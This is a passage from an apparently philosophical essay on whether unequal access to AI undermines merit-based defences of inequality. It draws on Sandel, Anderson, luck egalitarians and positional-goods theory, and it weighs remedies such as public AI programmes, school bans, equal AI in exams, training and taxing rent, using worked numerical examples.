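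If Sandel is right, unequal access to AI has the odd advantage of giving people an excuse for losing. When Rick gets the promotion because his parents bought him the AI, Paul can tell himself that he lost because of Rick's subscription. If everyone had the same AI, people would lose this excuse. In a reply to her critics, Anderson (1999) makes a similar point about low pay, which can come from a lack of talent or from caring more about something else. A state that makes people prove they lack talent before it helps them removes this ambiguity and, with it, their pride. Universal access to AI could do the same to Pam, because she could no longer attribute her low output to a lack of AI.

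But in our example, universal access also leaves Pam much less to be ashamed of, because it narrows Ruth's lead over her. And it avoids singling out Rick and Pam for AI on the ground that they are less able. Singling them out would send a message similar to the one from Anderson's imagined State Equality Board, which sends out cheques with letters explaining that the recipients' talents are too meagre to earn much.

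AI might weaken the winners' pride if people could see how much of the work it did, as they would whenever Rick's subscription lapsed. Anderson already thought that pride in high productivity was mostly misplaced. She argues that productivity belongs mainly to jobs rather than individuals, because society invests far more in some people's talents than in others' and gives some workers much more equipment. In her example, Michael Jordan couldn't have scored so many baskets if nobody had swept the court.

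The experiments on AI use give some reason to expect that people who use it will be admired less, since observers tend to pay them less and think them lazier. But this can create a new ranking that puts people who need AI below people who don't. Ruth can make 100 units without AI, so she could use it and still be known for managing alone. Pam nearly doubles her output with it, so she would be more exposed to contempt. Workers would then have a reason to hide their AI use, and hiding it would not make winners any humbler.

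People may also start ranking each other by how well they direct AI. This would suit Sandel's winners, because skill at directing AI belongs to the person and looks like intelligence. Someone who runs twenty agents could easily see herself as a commander and her colleagues as people who never learned. Because schooling and guidance seem to improve this skill, her pride could again rest partly on advantages she didn't earn. I suspect this ranking will last longer than contempt for AI users, which should fade as more people use AI.

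AI systems can also affect people's status through how they portray them. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue that demeaning portrayals of a group are unjust because they make it harder for its members to take part in society as equals. They add that even accurate portrayals can help maintain a hierarchy. Giving everyone a subscription wouldn't solve this, and might spread the portrayals further.

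### Replies from meritocrats and luck egalitarians

Meritocrats such as Mulligan think that fair reward is compatible with respect. An employer who promotes Ruth because she is the better analyst isn't judging her to be a better human being, just as Einstein's lack of merit at baseball didn't lower his worth as a person. Anderson's own view also relies partly on merit. She says that standing as equals requires careers open to talent, and she objects to the glass ceiling that keeps women out of top jobs, even though these women are hardly oppressed in other respects. If Rick gets ahead of Paul because Rick's parents bought him an AI, Paul can make a related complaint.

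Sandel's criticism is about how people behave, so showing that merit and worth are different ideas doesn't refute it. A meritocrat has a better answer if the rewards are modest. Under Aristotle's rule, Ruth earns 13% more than Rick when everyone has the AI, and it is hard to build much of a hierarchy on a gap that small. Pride and humiliation are more likely where small differences in performance bring very large differences in pay, and a meritocrat such as Mulligan would call much of that extra pay rent.

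Luck egalitarians have two replies. First, they deny that their view is insulting. Christiano (1999) argues that they needn't accept Anderson's description of it. Anderson concedes in her reply that compensating people for bad luck doesn't by itself treat them as inferior. In her view, the insult comes from compensating people for qualities that others look down on, or from making them prove that they aren't to blame. Buying Pam an AI because her family couldn't afford one does neither, so Anderson's criticism largely doesn't apply to the luck egalitarian case for wider access.

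Secondly, luck egalitarians argue that people can stand as equals and still have unfair shares. The table compares some likely verdicts.

| Case | Meritocrat who accepts talent | Luck egalitarian | Relational egalitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth earns €130 and Paul €100 because her family bought her AI, but both live well | Undeserved | Unjust | Acceptable, if she gains no power over him |
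| Pam freely refuses AI and ends up having to accept any terms an employer offers | Possibly deserved | Just, unless a minimum applies | Unjust |
| Everyone has the same AI from a company that can withdraw it at will | No objection | No objection | Unjust |

The first case is hard for relational egalitarians. Paul earns less than Ruth for the rest of his life because of who his parents are. He can vote, speak his mind and refuse a bad job, but he still seems to have a complaint. The other two cases are hard for anyone who looks only at shares, because something is wrong in both even though nobody has an undeserved lead.

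Arneson (1999), a luck egalitarian, replies to Anderson that equal relations matter only because they make people's lives go better. Anderson answers with the example of racially segregated schools. In 1954 the US Supreme Court cited research showing that segregation harmed black pupils. Anderson thinks segregation would have been just as wrong if those pupils had been strong enough to avoid harm, because it branded them as inferior. By the same reasoning, a firm that kept its best AI for employees from "good families" would wrong its other employees even if everyone earned the same and nobody minded.

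We can accept both complaints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers now defend hybrid views that combine fair shares with equal relations. A hybrid view seems the most plausible position on AI, because it lets Paul object to Ruth's unearned lead without claiming that she dominates him, and lets Pam object to her employer's power without proving that she had bad luck.

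### A minimum that rivals keep outrunning

Anderson accepts large inequalities once everyone has enough to stand as an equal. She says only envy could make her resent Bill Gates for being so much richer than her own prosperous family, as long as the super-rich don't use their money to buy elections or oppress people. She doubts that justice requires anything as strict as Rawls's difference principle, which could demand large sacrifices from people in the lower middle for tiny gains at the bottom. How much inequality is acceptable depends partly on how easily people can turn wealth into status and political influence.

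Relational egalitarians have reason to watch a large gap in AI more closely than an equally large gap in spending on most luxuries, such as yachts. Owning yachts gives a person little power over others, but someone with far better AI than everyone else can use it to lobby, sue and campaign as well as to write reports.

It is also harder to say how much AI is enough. Anderson defines the minimum by social norms, not by what other people have. Everyone needs clothes they can wear in public without shame, but that standard doesn't depend on what the richest person is wearing. Such a minimum works for understanding a lease, because Maria can do that however good her landlord's AI is.

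In a contest, her minimum does depend on what he has. Suppose each side's chance of winning a close legal dispute is proportional to the length of task its AI can handle:

Maria's chance = her AI's task length / (her AI's task length + the landlord's)

Maria's AI starts with a task length of 4 hours and the landlord's with 26 hours, the same lengths we gave Paul and Ruth earlier. The best systems' task length doubles every four months. The table shows Maria's chance of winning under three kinds of guaranteed minimum.

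| Maria's guaranteed AI | Now | In one year | In two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at today's level | 13% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Stays 11 months behind the best | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Stays 2 months behind the best | 41% | 41% | 41% |

In this model, a fixed minimum is soon of almost no use to Maria, even though her AI never gets worse. To keep her chances reasonable, the state would have to guarantee her a system only a couple of months behind her landlord's. The model exaggerates her disadvantage, because facts and law decide most disputes, and the number of good arguments may be limited. Once both systems can find them all, a better one adds nothing and a fixed minimum is enough.

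Where AI still decides the outcome, Anderson's principles seem to require more than a minimum. She says citizens need equal amounts of some things, such as votes, and a fair hearing in court is arguably one of them. A court could give both sides the same AI, or limit the length of their filings so that the landlord gains little from a better AI. This would follow her advice to stop people turning wealth into power, without requiring anyone to equalise AI everywhere else.

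A minimum can't guarantee, however, that Maria's taqueria survives if her competitor uses a better AI to win her customers. AI here is a positional good, so its value to her depends on what her rivals have. Anderson wouldn't promise to save the business, but she would want Maria to have a decent income, a real chance of other work and no need to beg her landlord for mercy if she lost it.

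## What would restore a merit-based defence

A decent income and the chance of other work would protect Maria if her taqueria closed, but they wouldn't show that her competitor had earned her customers. We can defend a result like that as deserved only if nobody is ahead because of a social advantage, the people with the most merit win, and pay matches merit. No single remedy makes all three true, and the right remedy depends on what people use AI for.

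### Positional goods

Sometimes one person's AI makes another person's less useful. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift published an influential account of such goods, which they call positional, in 2006. Brighouse's *More on Positional Goods* (2004) gives the abstract of an earlier draft. They define positional goods as those whose absolute value to the people who have them depends on those people's place in the distribution. Devon Cass traces the idea to Hirsch.

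A university place is the clearest case. Suppose a university has two places for our four workers, awards them by exam marks, and lets applicants bring their own AI. If only Ruth and Rick have one, they get the places with 130 and 115 marks. Now suppose the state gives Paul and Pam a basic AI that is half as useful as the best one. Paul rises from 100 to 115 and ties with Rick, while Pam rises from 60 to 87.5 and still gets no place. If the public AI had been slightly worse and taken Paul only to 114, he would have missed out too, despite gaining 14 marks.

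Medical advice differs from the university place. If Pam has chest pain and wants to know whether to see a doctor tonight, good advice is worth the same to her whatever Ruth's AI tells Ruth. Any improvement in Pam's AI helps her, even if Ruth's stays better. The remedy for medical advice is therefore to raise the minimum quality of AI people have, whereas the university place requires giving applicants equal AI or none.

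Many goods have both positional and non-positional value. Better medical advice might keep Ruth off sick leave and so help her get a promotion. Brighouse and Swift suggest that positional goods are more common than people usually recognise, but also that some goods have both kinds of value.

### Public access

Free or subsidised AI restores the premise about social advantage by making people's access depend less on their families and employers. South Korea's "AI for All" is the most ambitious attempt. It is due to launch on 15 December 2026 and will offer chatbots and agents connected to government systems (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*, 2026). The service is for all 52 million residents and will run through 2030 (Stan, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, 2026).

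The services are free and have no usage limits, but they may not be the best available. The Korea Times' *Can AI be a public utility?* (2026) explains that at least half of usage must run on qualifying Korean-developed models and at least another 30% on models from other Korean companies, which leaves at most 20% for foreign models. A Korean Rick whose parents pay for the best American system could still be ahead of a Korean Paul.

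The budget also suggests a fairly basic service. *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year* (Han and Shin, 2026) reports that about 170 billion of the 250 billion won will lease some 2,000 advanced chips. The total is about $189 million, or $3.60 per resident for the year, compared with $240 for a $20 monthly plan. The three groups of companies running the services each aim for 5 million monthly users. If they succeed and their users don't overlap, the state will spend about a dollar a month on each user and lease one chip for every 7,500 of them. That may be plenty for people who ask a few questions a day, but it wouldn't be enough if many of them used AI as heavily as O'Malley, who regularly exhausts a $20 plan.

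The number of monthly users measures how popular the programme is. To test whether it has restored the merit-based defence, we would compare people of similar ability who work equally hard, and check whether family income predicts their output less than it did before the programme.

South Korea will also help pay for better AI for a smaller group, university students. In 2027 the government will give universities about 20 billion won ($15.1 million) towards paid AI services, starting in March, and the universities will cover part of the cost, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea to offer uni students free access to paid generative AI* (2026). At $20 a month, the government's share would buy about 63,000 one-year subscriptions, far fewer than the country has students, though the universities' money and bulk discounts would increase that number.

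Giving only some people access to AI can create a new unfairness when the benefit depends on how they rank against others. Seoul's city government is giving 1,000 members of its Seoul Learn service free access to nine paid models (Lee, 2026, *Seoul Learn offers students free access to ChatGPT, other premium AI tools*). If those students compete for a fixed number of university places, some of their gain may come at the expense of equally poor students outside the scheme.

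OpenAI (2026) announced that it would give all Maltese citizens a year of ChatGPT Plus if they first completed a course. In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people started the course and 15,839 finished, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (2026). Reaching roughly one in twenty of the population is quick progress for a new scheme, but the people who never start may well include those with the least time or confidence. When the year ends, anyone who can't pay for the subscription is back where they began, unless the course taught them something that lasts.

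Under Frazier's proposal for the United States, the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and people could spend their monthly allowance with any certified supplier, so that the money doesn't subsidise one company. Frazier criticises the "Universal Basic Compute" proposed by OpenAI's Sam Altman because it would give everyone a share of OpenAI's own model. Frazier doesn't say how large the allowance should be. An allowance of $20 a month for about 340 million people would cost some $82 billion a year at retail prices. The state would have to provide a lower-quality service to cover everyone for a few dollars each.

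### The same AI for everyone in a contest

A university can give all its applicants equal AI in the exam hall, though not at home. This is much cheaper than universal access, because it pays for only a few hours of use. Where only rank matters, the university also doesn't need the newest system, because a two-year-old model is just as fair if everybody has to use it.

When all applicants use the same AI in the exam, Ruth and Paul both score 130 and take the two places. But if Rick has practised on a similar system all year and Paul hasn't, Rick will keep some of his advantage. The university could reduce it by letting all applicants practise on the exam's system for some months beforehand. To check whether that was enough, it could compare applicants who got the same marks without AI. If it was, those who had a paid subscription at home should do no better with the common tool than those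 who didn't.

The other problem is that marks bunch together, so luck decides more places. More testing would help. In the earlier example, Pam outscored Paul 24% of the time when both had AI, because luck moved each score by about 15 marks. If the university averaged their scores over four such exams, Pam would outscore Paul about 8% of the time.

### Contests without AI

Some contests are meant to test what a person can do alone. A hospital may want to know what a doctor would notice if the computers failed, and a language exam is pointless if a machine does the translating. Excluding AI from these contests repairs the premise that the winners have the most merit. It also stops AI subscriptions from affecting the result, which partly repairs the premise about social advantage, though Rick may still have gone to a better school.

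Under an effective ban, Ruth and Paul again get the two places, but if Rick can evade the ban, he comes top, so a ban that the university can't enforce may be worse than none. Supervision costs money, but examiners can check fairly cheaply whether it works by asking a random sample of candidates to explain their answers in person and comparing the marks for these explanations with the original marks.

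### The levelling-down objection

Critics of equality object that we can sometimes achieve it by making some people worse off and nobody better off, which seems perverse. A general ban on AI looks like a good example, since Ruth would lose 30 units of output and Rick 55, while Paul and Pam would still make 100 and 60. The objection seems decisive for medical advice, because taking away Ruth's AI could make her ill and wouldn't help Pam understand her chest pain.

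Positional goods are different because taking something from Ruth and Rick can improve Paul's position. With a ban, Paul gets a university place he would otherwise have lost to Rick. If the four workers share a fixed €320 in proportion to output, Paul's pay rises from €79 to €100 and Pam's from €47 to €60. Brighouse and Swift argue that levelling down a positional good can leave some people better off in other respects, and perhaps overall. They add that fair competition may be valuable in itself, which would justify some levelling down even if nobody gained.

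People who don't care about equality for its own sake can accept the first part of this reply. *Priority and Position* observes that anyone who thinks people's absolute well-being matters has a reason to equalise positional goods.

But it is only one reason, and others may outweigh it. Brighouse and Swift acknowledge that an unfair competition may make people worse off in one respect but better off overall. The ban that gets Paul his place also leaves buyers with 85 fewer units of output, and if those units were medicines, Paul might one day need them.

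In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Christopher Freiman makes a related argument about schools. Some philosophers want to cap spending on education because they give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Freiman replies that rich parents will favour their own children under any system, and that an equalised system is worse at turning this favouritism into benefits for poorer children. In the case of AI, rich parents might pay for a tool that a whole class uses. If the school forbids this, they can buy one for use at home, where no other child benefits.

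### The school bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, which have nearly 600,000 students (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). High schools may use a few vetted tools in at most five classes each. Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Both policies last one school year.

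New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defended the ban as a way to protect children's data and development, so it would be unfair to judge it only by its effect on competition. But it seems a weak way to restore the premise about social advantage, because schools can't control what parents buy. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that middle- and upper-income children would learn to use AI anyway and that poor children would suffer. If he is right, the ban stops Pam from using AI in the one place where she would have had the same AI as Rick.

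Brizard's argument assumes that children are better off with AI. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot have done worse in exams taken without it, so a ban might help Pam learn mathematics while Rick's AI does his homework. In that case, the ban would not have levelled anyone down. She could still fall behind him at working with AI, which is why New York lets older students try it.

A complete ban on AI in schools would most clearly harm students who need it to follow lessons. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that AI has many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English (*AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026). New York's ban makes exceptions for such students when they need AI to reach the curriculum, so it avoids some of that harm.

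Restrictions on AI are also hard to enforce. In Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026), the Stanford education professor Victor Lee points out that ordinary software increasingly includes generative AI. Google, for example, shows AI summaries above its search results, and Los Angeles has told students not to interact with them. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that favours restrictions, calls it lazy to argue that schools shouldn't try. She has a point about younger children, since an imperfect ban can still protect their learning. But such a ban is much less useful for homework that counts towards a place at a selective school, because students who ignore it gain an advantage over those who obey.

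Both districts previously banned ChatGPT around the beginning of 2023 and softened their positions within months. This time they could use the year to give students one test without AI and another with the same AI for everyone, then compare the results with those of similar districts that have no ban. If the gap between richer and poorer students grows on the second test, Brizard's worry is justified. If the gap also shrinks on the first, the districts will have to decide which gap matters more.

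### Teaching people to use AI

Even with the same AI, people gain different amounts, partly because some use it better than others. Suppose Pam has the best AI but no training, so she gains only half as much as she could. She makes 87.5 units, and with good training she would make 115.

Teaching Pam to direct AI repairs the premise about social advantage in a way that giving her a subscription doesn't, because the skill becomes her own and she may keep some of it if her access ends. Once everyone has had the same opportunity to learn, differences in how well people direct AI will depend more on talent and effort. *Agentic Inequality* suggests that developers could help by designing agents that explain their reasoning and make users more competent over time.

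Such courses can be short. Malta's takes about two hours, according to Smith in *Malta launches national AI literacy programme in partnership with Microsoft and OpenAI*. In Singapore, the ride-hailing company Grab and OpenAI have started a two-year programme that gives gig workers and small merchants training and free ChatGPT subscriptions. Around 50 female drivers and delivery riders attended the first workshop, according to Koh (2026) in *Free AI training and ChatGPT subscriptions for Grab platform workers, merchants*.

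A certificate shows that someone finished a course, but not whether her work improved. To test that, the organisers of a course with a waiting list could choose at random who goes first and later set everyone the same task with the same AI. The course has helped restore the merit-based defence if it raises people's results and those with little schooling catch up. If well-schooled people learn more from it, average output will rise, but the defence may be weaker than before.

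### Taxing the rent

Governments could leave access unequal but correct what people earn from it, which would restore the premise that pay matches merit. When only Ruth and Rick have the AI, about €21 of Rick's €91 is economic rent. Suppose the state takes that €21 and divides it between Paul and Pam in proportion to what they lost when the others got AI. Rick's income falls to €70, while Paul's rises to €92 and Pam's to €55.

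By the same measure, Ruth has no rent to tax. She earned €100 before anyone had AI, so with a €10 subscription she needs €110 to be as well off, but she now earns only €103. After paying for her AI she has €93, almost the same as Paul. Pay again follows talent fairly closely, but only because of the numbers invented for this example. Rick still produces more than Paul, so the tax won't stop an employer from promoting him.

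In practice, a tax office can see Rick's €91 but not the €70 he would have settled for. It would be easier to tax the suppliers, who may be collecting much of the rent through their prices anyway. Frazier suggests paying for the token allowance with a levy on the revenue of large AI companies, or with the Universal Service Fund charges that already support broadband. But revenue includes the return on a company's investment, so the levy would also tax that return, and the company might raise its prices in response. If Rick stopped using AI after the tax, or suppliers cut back on new systems, that would suggest the tax had taken more than rent.

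### Unequal pay without desert

A society could also let Rick earn more but stop saying that he deserves it. Airlines charge early bookers less in order to fill seats, not because early bookers are more deserving. Similarly, Rick's employer could pay him extra because it wants him to use AI. This defence relies on the prediction that Rick would produce less if he were paid less, and it doesn't repair any of the three premises.

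Employers can test that prediction by offering less. In our example, the incentive defence justifies only €10 of the €31 that Rick gained. It will also stop applying once using AI is routine, because nobody will need to pay workers extra to adopt it.

Without the claim of desert, people who do well can no longer treat their pay as recognition. Paul may be relieved, because he could earn less than Rick without concluding that he is the worse worker. But his main complaint was that Rick's parents decided which of them got ahead, and that complaint still holds even if unequal pay is a useful incentive.

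### What the four workers end up with

The table shows each remedy's effect on total output and on what each worker earns from the fixed €320, before anyone pays for AI. Teaching has no row because the example assumes that everyone who has AI already uses it well.

| Remedy | Output | Ruth | Paul | Rick | Pam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, so only Ruth and Rick have AI | 405 | €103 | €79 | €91 | €47 |
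| Basic public AI for Paul and Pam | 447.5 | €93 | €82 | €82 | €63 |
| The best AI for everyone | 490 | €85 | €85 | €75 | €75 |
| No AI for anyone | 320 | €100 | €100 | €60 | €60 |
| Tax on Rick's rent, shared by Paul and Pam | 405 | €103 | €92 | €70 | €55 |
| Incentive pay only, so buyers keep Rick's €21 | 405 | €103 | €79 | €70 | €47 |

With the basic public AI, Paul and Rick earn the same, so a rich family adds as much to a person's earnings as talent does. That is a large improvement on the present arrangement, but a meritocrat could hardly say it restores the merit-based defence of inequality.

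Pam does best under universal access, but Paul earns €15 more under a ban, because AI makes his talent less scarce. This comparison slightly understates the benefits of universal access, which produces 53% more than a ban, so buyers would probably spend more or pay less for each unit. If total spending rose by 18%, to about €377, Paul would earn €100 under universal access, the same as under a ban.

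Universal access still leaves the talented pair €10 ahead of the others. Meritocrats who accept natural advantage can defend that gap, but luck egalitarians can't. Universal access also leaves Ruth and Paul level, as intended. But an employer with one promotion to give then can't choose between them on output, and Ruth's family connections may still get her the promotion.
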